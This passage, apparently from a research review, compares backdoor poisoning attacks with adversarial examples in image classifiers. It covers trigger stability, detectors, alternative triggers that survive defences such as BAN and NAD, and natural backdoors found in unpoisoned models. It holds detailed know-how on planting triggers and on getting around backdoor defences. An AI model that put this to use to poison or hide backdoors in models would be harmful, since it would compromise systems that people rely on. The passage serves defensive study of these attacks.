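A network's learning ability may affect backdoors and adversarial examples in opposite ways. *Attack of the Tails* found that the Southwest backdoor was easier to plant in a wider network, while Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks resisted adversarial examples better. If both weaknesses came from spare capacity, more capacity should make both worse. But Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training and the Southwest experiments did not, so the comparison is only suggestive.

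### Chosen triggers and searched perturbations

Li and colleagues also stress that a backdoor attacker knows the trigger in advance, whereas finding an adversarial example often takes many queries and is therefore too slow for many real-time attacks. *PNAct* (2025), a paper on backdoors in reinforcement learning, points out that random or simple patterns work poorly as adversarial perturbations, but a block of colour is enough for a backdoor. If models already responded to every pattern an attacker might pick, poisoning would be unnecessary. The attacker's freedom to choose the trigger is therefore evidence that training on the poisoned data creates the response.

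Universal perturbations weaken this contrast, because a single search finds one that works on many inputs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) argues that they are still less effective than backdoors, and that a single trigger works on any model trained on the poisoned data. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), triggers are also more robust to changes in viewpoint or lighting.

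Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that backdoors can be smaller and do more than adversarial examples. They planted a backdoor in an ImageNet model with a single pixel as its trigger. Another backdoor switched a model from counting the faces in a photograph to recognising particular people. Adversarial examples can also make a network perform a different task, but the one they cite covered almost 90% of the image.

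Some backdoor attackers search for a trigger by computing a universal perturbation on an existing network. They then poison the training data with it, so the backdoor strengthens a weakness that was already there. The survey reports that these optimised triggers often overfit to one network architecture or one state of the model. A simple patch doesn't have this problem, because its effect comes from the poisoned training data.

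Edge-case triggers fit the separate-causes view best. The survey's examples include green cars and cars with racing stripes, which a poisoned network mislabels in unaltered photographs. In the notation for adversarial examples, the change $\delta$ is zero, so the attacker has no change to optimise and no limit on the size of $\delta$ would exclude the attack.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov nevertheless see a similarity between the two attacks, because in both the input contains a feature that the model treats as predictive of a class. An adversarial attacker has to find such a feature, while a backdoor attacker introduces one during training. This is close to the view of triggers as planted features, and it means the attacks could have different causes but share a mechanism. Testing this requires measuring how models respond to both kinds of input.

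### How stable predictions are around a trigger

In *Backdoor Smoothing*, smoothness means that random noise rarely changes a prediction. To measure it, Grosse and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an input many times. With $p_k(x)$ for the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to class $k$, their measure is the entropy

$$W_\sigma(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln p_k(x).$$

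The entropy of the labels is zero if every copy gets the same label, 0.69 if the copies split evenly between two classes, and 2.30 if they split evenly among ten. In the experiments, 250 noisy copies per image were enough for a stable estimate.

The experiments used small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The triggers were small patterns that replaced pixels in the lower right corner. In some runs 15% of the training images were poisoned, and in others only about 250 out of more than 50,000. Successful triggers worked on at least about 99% of test images.

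Predictions for triggered images were more stable than those for clean images. Adding a pattern that the network had not seen in training did not make predictions more stable. More reliable triggers also gave more stable predictions, with a correlation between attack success and average $W$ of $-0.77$ on CIFAR-10 and $-0.58$ on Fashion-MNIST.

Grosse and colleagues then tested whether the spread of $W$ across a group of images reveals a trigger. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. For triggers, the AUC was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST.

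For universal perturbations it was 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on Fashion-MNIST. A value near zero means that $W$ varied more across images with a universal perturbation than across clean ones, the opposite of the result for triggered images. Grosse and colleagues call these results inconclusive. They point out that a universal perturbation, unlike their triggers, does not have to give all images the same label.

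The results suggest that triggered inputs lie well inside the region of the target class, while many adversarial examples lie close to its boundary. This difference can arise even when both attacks exploit the same weakness. We can illustrate this with the two-coordinate classifier that has a weight of 40 on $x_2$, by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to both coordinates of a typical input of class $-1$.

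| Input | Score | Noisy copies that change label | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $-1$ | 11% | 0.34 |
| With $x_2$ raised by 0.025 | 0, on the boundary | 50% | 0.69 |
| With the trigger, $x_2$ raised by 0.1 | $+3$ | About 1 in 11,000 | 0.001 |

The change of 0.025 is almost exactly the smallest adversarial change for this classifier, and it is a quarter of the size of the trigger. Both work because of the large weight on $x_2$. Their stability differs only because the trigger moves the input further past the boundary.

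Another experiment by Grosse and colleagues supports this explanation. They ran Neural Cleanse, a detection method that searches a trained network for the smallest pattern that sends all images to one class, on poisoned and unpoisoned networks. The patterns it found worked on every held-out image. Their stability test also detected all of these patterns, including those from unpoisoned networks, so predictions can be stable without poisoning. A pattern that has to work on every image must be strong enough for the most resistant ones, so it moves typical images well past the decision boundary.

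The triggered region may also be less broad than $W$ suggests, because a region can be stable under random noise and still be thin in one direction. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, assume that triggers survive most small random changes, even though subtracting a small trigger is also a small change and would restore the correct label. They reconcile the two by arguing that random noise in a high-dimensional space rarely points in the direction that would remove the trigger. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, noise as long as the trigger typically moves an image only about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or a fifty-fifth, as far along the trigger's direction as the trigger does.

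The CIFAR-10 networks in *Backdoor Smoothing* also had only about 60% clean accuracy, because Grosse and colleagues stopped training early to keep overfitting from affecting the results. Such networks probably have low confidence on many clean images, which would exaggerate the contrast with triggered ones. The Fashion-MNIST networks had about 90% clean accuracy and showed the same contrast, so early stopping cannot explain all of it.

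### Detectors that work on both attacks

One argument against the separate-causes view draws on research into defences. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adapted four detectors of adversarial examples to detect triggered inputs. They made the adversarial examples with C&W, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. The backdoored networks classified digits, traffic signs and faces. The trigger was a white square for the digits and signs, and either a square or a pattern spread over the whole image for the faces.

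Two of the detectors compare an input's internal representation with those of normal images that have the same predicted label. Kernel density estimation measures how close the input is to those images in the last hidden layer. Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the input's distances to its nearest neighbours in several late layers.

The activation-space detector trains a simple classifier on the activations of each layer and checks how often the predicted label changes from one layer to the next. Model mutation makes 100 altered networks by adding random noise to the original network's weights, then counts how many give the input a different label.

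The table gives AUC scores, with the score for adversarial examples before the score for triggered inputs.

| Detector | Digits | Traffic signs | Faces, square | Faces, spread pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.71 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.76 |
| Activation space | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.96 |
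| Model mutation | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.81 |

The detectors often worked better on triggered inputs than on the adversarial examples they were designed for. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the larger distance between triggered inputs and normal images. The pattern that was spread over the whole face was harder to detect.

In the early layers, adversarial examples and triggered inputs both still resembled images of their original class, and the label changed in later layers. The activation-space detector could hardly distinguish them. Both also tended to lie far from normal images with the same predicted label.

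Adversarial examples and triggered images behaved in opposite ways in the model-mutation test. Small changes to the weights altered the labels of many adversarial examples but of few normal or triggered images. Larger changes altered the labels of most normal images, while triggered images usually kept theirs. The test marks an input as adversarial if its label changes too easily, so Jin and colleagues had to reverse it to mark an input as triggered if its label hardly changes. The reversed test caught 80% to 90% of triggered inputs. The high scores in the last row of the table are therefore evidence that the attacks differ, even though one method detects both.

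Two other defences failed on triggered inputs for the same reason. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours or blurs the image and checks whether the network's confidence changes. Region-based classification takes the most common label among noisy copies of the input. Such treatment often stops adversarial changes from working, but the triggers still worked.

The shared signs are weak evidence of a shared cause, because successful attacks of both kinds would be about as likely to produce them if their causes were different. A picture of a frog that a network labels "truck" still has the edges and textures of a frog. Its early activations will resemble those of other frogs, and something must change in later layers to produce the output "truck". Its final representation is also likely to differ from those of ordinary trucks, whatever caused the error. A useful control would be natural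 images that an unpoisoned network misclassifies without any attack. If they show the same signs, the detectors are responding to a mismatch between content and label.

The opposite signs are not decisive either. C&W is designed to make the smallest possible change, so its adversarial examples lie near the decision boundary. A fairer comparison would apply a fixed perturbation to an unpoisoned network, using one that is as large as the trigger and has a single target class. The Neural Cleanse patterns come closest to this, and they affected stability in a similar way to planted triggers.

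An experiment that changes a model's weights could provide stronger evidence. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) study attacks on merged models, which combine the weights of several fine-tuned models. They distinguish injected triggers, fixed patterns such as a white square, from inherent triggers, which the attacker optimises to exploit the original model's adversarial weaknesses. They plant a white-square backdoor in a model and subtract a clean model's weights from its weights. Subtracting the resulting difference from a merged model also weakens attacks that use inherent triggers.

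This result suggests that the two kinds of trigger depend on partly the same weights. But an attacker who uses an inherent trigger also fine-tunes the model to respond to it, so Pawlak and colleagues' subtraction may remove only what that fine-tuning added. The subtraction would be evidence of a shared cause if it also weakened the same optimised patch on a model that nobody had trained to respond to it.

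### Where the views make different predictions

If both attacks exploit the features that most influence a model's output, an adversarial search on a poisoned model should often find the planted trigger or another pattern with the same internal effect. If the causes are separate, the search should mostly find weaknesses the model would have had without the poison. Abad and colleagues report that targeted PGD can reach the backdoor through patterns unlike the original trigger, and *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) finds that a poisoned model's adversarial examples have internal features close to those of triggered images. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) suggests that the search activates the same "backdoor neurons" as the trigger.

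PGD's success on a poisoned model does not settle whether backdoors and adversarial examples have the same cause. PGD follows the gradient towards any shortcut, including one that poisoning created and that is unrelated to ordinary adversarial examples. The comparison also needs an unpoisoned model trained on the same clean data, to show which weaknesses exist without poisoning.

Unpoisoned models provide a more direct test. If backdoors and adversarial examples share a cause, some of these models should contain natural backdoors, which are small fixed patterns that make a model assign most images to one class. The patterns that Neural Cleanse found in Grosse and colleagues' clean networks count against the strict view that only poisoning creates such backdoors. A weaker version of the separate-causes view could still hold if natural patterns have to be much larger than planted ones, or if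 they work on fewer images.

The two views also imply different results for adversarial training. If a trigger is another non-robust feature, training a model to withstand small changes should also weaken the backdoor. If the causes are separate, adversarial training could reduce one vulnerability while leaving the other unchanged or even increasing it. A fair test needs a trigger within the perturbation budget, because a larger one could survive adversarial training under either view. Edge-case triggers need a separate test. If the training set contains a photograph of a Southwest plane labelled "truck", adversarial training will alter the photograph but keep the false label, which teaches the model to make the same mistake on nearby images.

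## Do adversarial attacks find the planted backdoor?

In the two-coordinate example, poisoning cuts the smallest adversarial change from about 1 to about 0.05, and it also turns this change in a new direction. The poisoned classifier uses the score $x_1 + 20x_2$, and the shortest change that raises the score by 1 follows the direction of the weights, $(1, 20)$. Its length is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 20^2}} \approx 0.05.$$

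The cosine of the angle between this change and the trigger, which alters only $x_2$, is $20/\sqrt{401} \approx 0.999$, so the two point in almost the same direction. An adversary who has never seen the trigger and only looks for the smallest change that works will therefore find a close match to the trigger, at about half its length.

If poisoned neural networks behave in the same way, adversarial attacks on them should often make the network predict the target class and should alter its activations much as the trigger does. Three groups have tested this on image classifiers, and their results conflict.

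### What holds for linear classifiers

Mu, Niu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They consider a linear classifier with $K$ classes, trained after an attacker has added a fixed pattern $P$ to $\ell$ of the training examples. The classifier separates the clean examples with margin $\tau$. Let $r$ be an untargeted adversarial change and $r_P$ the part of it that points along $P$. With $c = \sqrt 2 - 1$ and $s = \ell |P|^2$, their bound is

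$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \ge \frac{cs}{\sqrt{c^2 s^2 + (s+u)^2}}, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt 2\, K}{e^{\tau} + K}.$$

The left side is the absolute value of the cosine between the adversarial change and the trigger. More poisoned examples, a stronger pattern and a wider margin all raise the bound. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, an extended version of the paper by Niu and colleagues, also assumes that the clean examples lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input and that the perturbation budget is limited.

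Both papers conclude that the adversarial change is very similar to the trigger, but the bound on their cosine similarity permits a large difference. The bound can never exceed $c/\sqrt{c^2+1} \approx 0.38$, which corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees, however much poison the attacker adds. A cosine of 0.38 would still be far too high for a coincidence, because two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

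The subspace assumption matters because it means the model has little weight outside the clean data's subspace except what the trigger adds. If training starts from zero weights, each step adds multiples of the training examples to them, so only poisoned examples can add weight outside that subspace. Neural networks start from random weights instead, and may keep them in directions outside the subspace.

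Suppose the two-coordinate classifier has a third input, $x_3$, which is zero in all the training data and has kept a random weight of 100. Before poisoning, the smallest adversarial change has length 0.0100 and alters almost nothing but $x_3$. After poisoning, the score is $x_1 + 20x_2 + 100x_3$, and the smallest change has length 0.0098 and a cosine of only 0.2 with the trigger. The backdoor works exactly as it did without $x_3$, but an adversarial search mostly finds the sensitivity to $x_3$ that existed before poisoning. In a network with more than two classes, exploiting that sensitivity may also lead to a different class from the one the attacker chose.

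PGD with a per-pixel limit tends to change most pixels by the full budget, because each contributes a little to the loss. A white square of $3 \times 3$ pixels changes only 27 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. An adversarial change that uses the full budget everywhere can't have a cosine similarity above $\sqrt{27/3072} \approx 0.09$ with this square, even if both have the same effect on the network. Comparing pixels would therefore miss a real similarity, so the experiments compare predicted labels or internal activations.

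### Where untargeted attacks end

Mu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a clean network, the adversarial examples spread almost evenly over the nine wrong classes, with about 11% in each. On poisoned networks, at least 40% were classified as the backdoor's target class. When they repeated the experiment with each of the ten classes as the target, the most common wrong label changed to match. This rules out the explanation that one class is the most common wrong label in every network.

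They saw the same pattern with patches, blended images, stripes and WaNet's warping, and on a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. It appeared even when the trigger moved each image to the next class in the list instead of one fixed target. However, they chose the adversarial attack's parameters separately for each type of backdoor, so the 40% figure is hard to compare with results at a fixed budget.

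Karayalçin and colleagues ran the same attack on vision transformers from a public collection of backdoored models. They used five steps of untargeted PGD on 3,200 clean images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels (8/255). The table gives the share of adversarial examples that the models classified as the target class when 10% of the training images were poisoned. The last row shows what the share would be if all wrong classes were equally likely. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

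| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 20% | 7.6% | – |
| TrojanNN patch | 18% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Blended image | 19% | 0.2% | – |
| WaNet warping | 38% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| SSBA, a faint pattern computed for each image | 16% | 0.1% | 70% |
| BPP, a reduced range of colours | 21% | 41% | – |
| Equal shares | 11% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

On CIFAR-100, a large share of the adversarial examples was classified as the backdoor's target class only with BPP. With BadNets and WaNet, the target class's share was several times what an even split across classes would give, but other classes in the same networks had similar shares. The researchers also tested poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. Across all three rates, the target class's share on CIFAR-10 was 11% to 38% in 17 of the 18 networks and 59% in the other, which was backdoored with BPP.

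Karayalçin and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 results as closer to those of Niu and colleagues, and most of the shares are above 11%. But for the two patches, the blended image and SSBA, the share stayed between 14% and 21% whether the attacker had poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the images. Because it varied so little with the trigger or the amount of poison, this may just be the share that the target class receives in any such network. All these backdoors had the same target class, so the results can't show whether the backdoor or the class itself explains the share, as experiments that rotate the target can. Attacking an unpoisoned transformer would show how many adversarial examples the class normally receives.

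How well a trigger works is a poor guide to how easily an adversarial search will find the target class. In two networks backdoored with SSBA on Tiny ImageNet, the trigger worked on 98.9% of images with 5% poison and 99.3% with 10%. But 4% of adversarial examples landed in the target class in one network and 70% in the other.

Abad and colleagues found the opposite of the 40% result on CIFAR-10. They ran 20 steps of untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255 on ResNet-18 networks backdoored with four kinds of trigger. The backdoor's target class was among the classes that the adversarial examples reached least often. For WaNet, 1.03% of the adversarial examples reached it, about a tenth of what an equal split across classes would give. They explain that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest decision boundary, and that most images aren't near the region where the backdoor is active.

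The number of classes may partly explain the disagreement. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples favour the target class mainly in datasets with few classes, which makes sense because adding classes adds boundaries that could be nearest. But this can't be the only reason, since Mu and colleagues saw the effect with 43 classes and Abad and colleagues didn't see it with ten.

The number of steps doesn't explain the difference either. Abad and colleagues used the same budget as Karayalçin and colleagues and four times as many steps, but found a much smaller share in the target class. The effect of the budget is harder to judge. A small budget favours the closest boundary, whereas a larger one may let PGD reach a more distant region where the loss is higher. If Mu and colleagues chose large budgets for some backdoors, that could have raised their shares.

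The networks also differed in quality. Mu and colleagues' networks had a clean accuracy of 94% to 95% on CIFAR-10, and the WaNet trigger worked on 99.5% of images. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. Their ResNet-18 reached only 79% accuracy, and WaNet worked on 60% of images. A less accurate network probably has boundaries close to many images for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, like the weight on $x_3$ in the example above. But a weak backdoor can't fully explain Abad and colleagues' result, because the BadNets patch worked on 97% of images and its target class was also rare among the adversarial examples.

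Mu and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence that poisoning can redirect untargeted attacks, because it includes clean networks and every choice of target. The other experiments show that poisoning doesn't always redirect these attacks, even when the backdoor works almost perfectly. An attack can instead exploit weaknesses that the network would have without poisoning.

### What the attacks change inside the network

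An adversarial example can be classified as the target class without using the backdoor. Abad and colleagues give the example of a cat that a network labels "dog". If "dog" is the target class, the attack may have produced the same internal response as the trigger, or it may have activated features the network uses to recognise real dogs. To tell which happened, researchers have to look at the network's activations.

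Mu and colleagues measured the distance between adversarial examples and triggered images using activations in the last convolutional layer. For WaNet, the distance was 48.1 when the adversarial examples came from attacking a clean network and 15.9 when they came from attacking the poisoned one. For blended images, it fell from 124.2 to 75.1.

The predicted labels offer a simpler explanation for at least part of this similarity. The poisoned networks assigned a large share of their adversarial examples to the target class, as they do with nearly all triggered images. Images with the same predicted label usually have similar activations this late in a network, whatever produced the label. The researchers' activation plot shows ordinary images of the target class in the same area as the triggered images and many of the adversarial examples.

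Karayalçin and colleagues made a more informative comparison because they looked at every layer. They computed how PGD changed the activations of the transformer's summary token, which collects information from the whole image. They then measured the cosine between this change and the backdoor direction, which is the average change that the trigger causes. The table shows the average cosine on CIFAR-100 with 10% poison, separately for adversarial examples that the model assigned to the target class and for all others.

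| Trigger | Layer 6, target class | Layer 6, other classes | Layer 11, target class | Layer 11, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPP | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| WaNet | 0.68 | −0.13 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| BadNets patch | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| TrojanNN patch | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

For all four triggers, the cosine in layer 11 was higher when the adversarial example ended in the target class. This is expected near the output, where the activations must favour the predicted class. Layer 6 is more informative about how the examples reached the target class. For BPP and WaNet, those examples had already moved strongly along the backdoor direction by layer 6, but for the patches they had not, so the attack probably reached the target class by another route.

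Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this difference to the perturbation budget. PGD can imitate a slight warp or a small reduction in colours without changing any pixel by more than 8 levels, but it can't produce a bright patch. An airline's colours on a plane's fuselage would also exceed the budget, so PGD would probably have trouble imitating an edge-case trigger too, though none of these studies tested one.

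However, subtle triggers did not always lead adversarial examples to the target class. SSBA is also hard to see and worked on about 98% of images in the CIFAR-100 network with 5% poison, but only one of the 3,200 adversarial examples ended in its target class. With WaNet on CIFAR-10, 38% of adversarial examples ended in the target class, but their average cosine with the backdoor direction in the middle layers was only about 0.2 and varied widely from image to image. Some of them seem to have used the backdoor direction while others did not, so the share of adversarial examples in the target class is not a good measure of how many exploit the backdoor.

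The researchers also ran PGD for 15 steps, starting from triggered images. The attack was again untargeted, so it only had to move the image out of the target class. On CIFAR-100, Karayalçin and colleagues report that 20% to 50% of the images returned to their original class, compared with about 1% if every class had been equally likely. The upper end is doubtful because it comes from TrojanNN, for which the main results give 35% to 48% but the counts in the appendix give only 5% to 11%. For the other triggers, the share was between about 18% and 33%. On CIFAR-10, it reached 71% for the BadNets patch.

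In the later layers, PGD moved the activations of triggered images strongly against the backdoor direction. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-100, the average cosine in layer 11 was $-0.82$ for images that returned to their original class and $-0.70$ for the rest. PGD could change brightness by at most 8 levels, so the white patch stayed almost white. It must have counteracted the patch's internal effect through image changes that don't resemble removing the patch.

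This shows that adversarial changes can act on the backdoor direction, but not that the two weaknesses share an origin. The network predicts the target class for a triggered image mainly because of the trigger, so any successful attack on that prediction has to weaken the trigger's effect. The original object is still in the picture, and its class is often the next most probable. Karayalçin and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that PGD needs more steps to change the label of a triggered image than of a clean one. This fits Grosse and colleagues' result that predictions for triggered images are unusually stable.

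A network's owner can also plant a backdoor to detect adversarial attacks. Shan, Wenger and colleagues did this in *Gotta Catch'Em All* (2020), using what they called a "trapdoor". According to Mu and colleagues, the trapdoor can cause an attack to produce adversarial examples whose internal features resemble the trapdoor's, which lets the defender detect the attack. This supports the prediction from the two-coordinate example, but the defender designed this weakness to attract attacks. An attacker has no reason to design a trigger this way, and the results for SSBA and the patches suggest that backdoors don't always attract attacks by accident.

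### Alternative triggers

If an adversarial search can reach the backdoor without imitating the trigger, other patterns should also activate it. Such a pattern, called an alternative trigger, sends images to the target class even though the attacker never used it in training. Anyone who finds one can exploit the backdoor, so blocking only the original trigger does not remove the danger.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, found such patterns with access to the poisoned model and some test images, but not to the trigger or the training data. They first made the classifier more robust by smoothing it. The smoothed classifier adds random noise $\delta$ to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a denoising network $D$, and outputs the label that the original classifier $f$ gives most often:

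$$f_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \arg\max_c\, \Pr\big[f(D(x+\delta)) = c\big].$$

They then ran an untargeted adversarial attack with a large budget on the smoothed classifier. Adversarial examples for an ordinary network usually look like noise, but those for a robust network contain recognisable patterns. When the attack was run on backdoored classifiers that distinguished pandas from aeroplanes, with "aeroplane" as the target class, the altered pandas had distinct patches of colour. These patches were much less common with clean classifiers. Their colours mostly matched the trigger's, except when the trigger was random noise.

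A person then chose a conspicuous region and either cut it out or made a plain patch of the same colour. These patches came from a few images but also worked on other test images, succeeding about as often as the original trigger or more often. To check whether they had just made adversarial patches that would fool any classifier, Sun and colleagues tried the procedure on clean classifiers, and it did not break them.

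Smoothing may be why this method finds the backdoor when plain PGD often doesn't. Random noise undoes ordinary adversarial changes more easily than it undoes triggers, so an attack on the smoothed classifier has fewer ordinary weaknesses to exploit and finds the planted one more easily.

Sun and colleagues designed the method for patches and say that it does not apply directly to triggers such as warping or blended images. It also depends on human judgement, and they acknowledge that their own experience may have helped them pick good regions, so they tested it with other users and got promising results. They conclude that a poisoned classifier has no secret backdoor, since anyone with access to the model can exploit it. That conclusion does not extend to the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which an attacker can plant without poisoned data and no efficient search can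 find.

Abad and colleagues looked for alternative triggers with targeted attacks instead. Their feature-guided attack alters an image to maximise

$$J(x) = -L(\theta, x, t) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle,$$

within the perturbation budget. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class $t$, as in targeted PGD. The second rewards activations $\varphi(x)$ that point along the backdoor direction $d$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The purpose of this term is to make the attack use the backdoor and not some unrelated weakness. To estimate $d$, however, one has to know the original trigger, so the method serves to study backdoors more than to discover them.

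Targeted PGD without this guidance already succeeded in many cases. The table shows how often it moved images to the target class of a poisoned ResNet-18.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 32/255 | Tiny ImageNet, budget 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, budget 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 98.2% | 99.9% | 34.5% | 93.2% |
| Blended image | 97.0% | 99.7% | 91.5% | 98.1% |
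| WaNet warping | 99.1% | 100% | 50.6% | 96.4% |
| Input-dependent pattern | 22.3% | 93.6% | 10.7% | 68.8% |

Abad and colleagues take these rates as a sign that alternative triggers are common, but the rates don't rise with the strength of the backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the WaNet trigger worked on 60% of images, while targeted PGD with the small budget succeeded on 99%. The input-dependent trigger worked on 88% of images, but PGD succeeded on 22%. If PGD mainly reached the target class through the backdoor, a more effective backdoor should have made the attack easier.

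The guidance term did not raise the success rate either. With a budget of 32/255, the feature-guided attack did no better than targeted PGD for any of the four triggers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, even though it ran for 200 steps instead of 20. Its activations did align more closely with the backdoor direction, which the second term optimizes for.

That closer match is weak evidence that the attack used the backdoor, because Abad and colleagues measured it in the activations just before the final classification step. Their own analysis shows that the backdoor direction there strongly raises the target class's score and has little effect on the other scores. Almost anything that makes the network predict the target class will therefore tend to move the activations in this direction. Karayalçin and colleagues found that the BadNets patch and ordinary adversarial examples had little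 in common in the middle layers and became more similar only near the output. A match in the middle layers would be better evidence of a shared mechanism.

Abad and colleagues also added increasing amounts of the backdoor direction to the activations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the trigger's full effect, and to nearly 100% at the full effect. So adding the direction is enough to produce the wrong label, but this doesn't show that only the planted backdoor can move an image along it.

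### Attacks that still work after a defence

Abad and colleagues' main practical claim is that common defences remove the trigger but leave the backdoor in place. They tested two methods that repair a poisoned network by further training. BAN trains it while adversarially disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate a clean network's internal attention. On CIFAR-10, the original triggers worked on 9% to 21% of images after BAN and 8% to 10% after NAD, close to the 10% expected by chance. The feature-guided attack still succeeded on 74% to 87% after BAN and 63% to 85% after NAD.

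In another test, the researchers trained the network for five epochs on data that included triggered images with correct labels. The original trigger then worked about as often as chance, except when it was input-dependent. The feature-guided attack, however, often remained highly effective.

Abad and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the alternative triggers, training the network to give the altered images their correct labels. For the BadNets patch, WaNet and the blended image on CIFAR-10, the alternative triggers still worked on more than 95% of images, and a new search was just as successful. They infer that the backdoor occupies a broad region, so blocking one trigger leaves many others that work.

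Ordinary adversarial examples would produce the same results. Five epochs of training were enough to make a network ignore most of the original triggers, which follow a fixed rule. The alternative triggers differ for every image, so a network can't learn to ignore one common pattern. They survived the same training, which makes them look less like the planted trigger. The attacks that succeeded after BAN and NAD could also have exploited weaknesses that the network would have had without any poison.

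Ruling this out would require running the same attacks on clean networks. Abad and colleagues trained clean networks but only applied the original triggers to them. These worked no more often than chance, which shows that the networks did not respond to those patterns. Neither the main text nor the appendices report targeted PGD or the feature-guided attack on a clean network. Both would probably succeed often, since Huang and colleagues' positive triggers worked on most images in an unpoisoned network.

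The paper's definition of a trigger has the same problem. It covers any rule that changes an input only slightly and nearly always produces the target class. Targeted PGD on a clean network fits this definition whenever it succeeds often enough. By this definition, clean networks have triggers too, so finding one in a poisoned network doesn't show that the backdoor is still there.

A comparison between clean and poisoned networks also needs a suitable perturbation budget. In the two-coordinate example, an attack with a budget of 0.08 almost always succeeds on the poisoned classifier and fails on the clean one, but an attack with a budget of 2 succeeds on both, so its success is not evidence of poisoning. For real networks, the useful measure is the smallest budget at which targeted PGD reaches the target class, compared with the same measure on a network trained on the same clean data. The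 poisoned network's other classes provide a second comparison. If PGD needs at least as large a budget to reach the target class as it does to reach the other nine, its success there does not come from the backdoor.

Abad and colleagues suggest another useful test, which is to look for a single pattern that works on many images and several models. Their own alternative triggers each work on only one image and one model. Sun and colleagues' patches meet part of this standard, since each works on many images and the same procedure fails on clean classifiers. These patches are the best evidence so far that training a network on one trigger also makes it respond to others.

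## Do models that nobody poisoned contain triggers?

If backdoors and adversarial examples share a cause, fixed patterns that act like triggers should exist in clean models too. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were early evidence of this, although the researchers did not choose the resulting labels. The adversarial patch, introduced by Brown, Mané and colleagues in 2017, is closer to a backdoor trigger. It covers part of a picture with a fixed design, computed to make an unmodified network assign almost any picture to a class the attacker chooses. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that Neural Cleanse and similar detectors look for the smallest adversarial patch, a connection the papers on these detectors never explained.

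A patch can always succeed by covering most of the picture, so a pattern in a clean model counts as evidence of a trigger only if it works at a size that a backdoor attacker would use.

### A search through 56 clean models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, applied such a limit. They downloaded 40 image classifiers, half for CIFAR-10 and half for ImageNet, along with 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse program code. They then took 20 published backdoor attacks and looked for triggers of the same forms in these clean models. For a patch, the trigger is

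$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p,$$

where the mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel to replace, $p$ is the pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For filters and other changes to the whole image, $T$ encodes the image, passes it through a convolutional layer and decodes it again. In both cases the search adjusts $T$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[L(\theta, T(x), t) + \lambda\left(\frac{d(T(x),x)}{\beta}\right)^{b}\right], \qquad b > 1.$$

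The first term is the loss on the target class $t$. The second penalises the size $d$ of the change, and rises steeply as $d$ approaches the limit $\beta$. The measure of size depends on the attack, and could be, for example, the number of altered pixels for a patch or a distance between internal features for a filter. A trigger counted only if it was no larger than the one in the corresponding poisoning attack.

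Most searches used 100 CIFAR-10 images or 300 ImageNet images, and the researchers measured success on the whole test set. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The table shows how triggers that worked across all classes performed on the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, giving each network's best result among the five or six target classes tried.

| Form of trigger | Average success | Lowest network | Highest network |
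|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.3% | 75.9% | 95.5% |
| Input-dependent pattern | 57.7% | 37.5% | 82.1% |
| Half of another image | 99.95% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Blended image | 86.4% | 61.3% | 99.9% |
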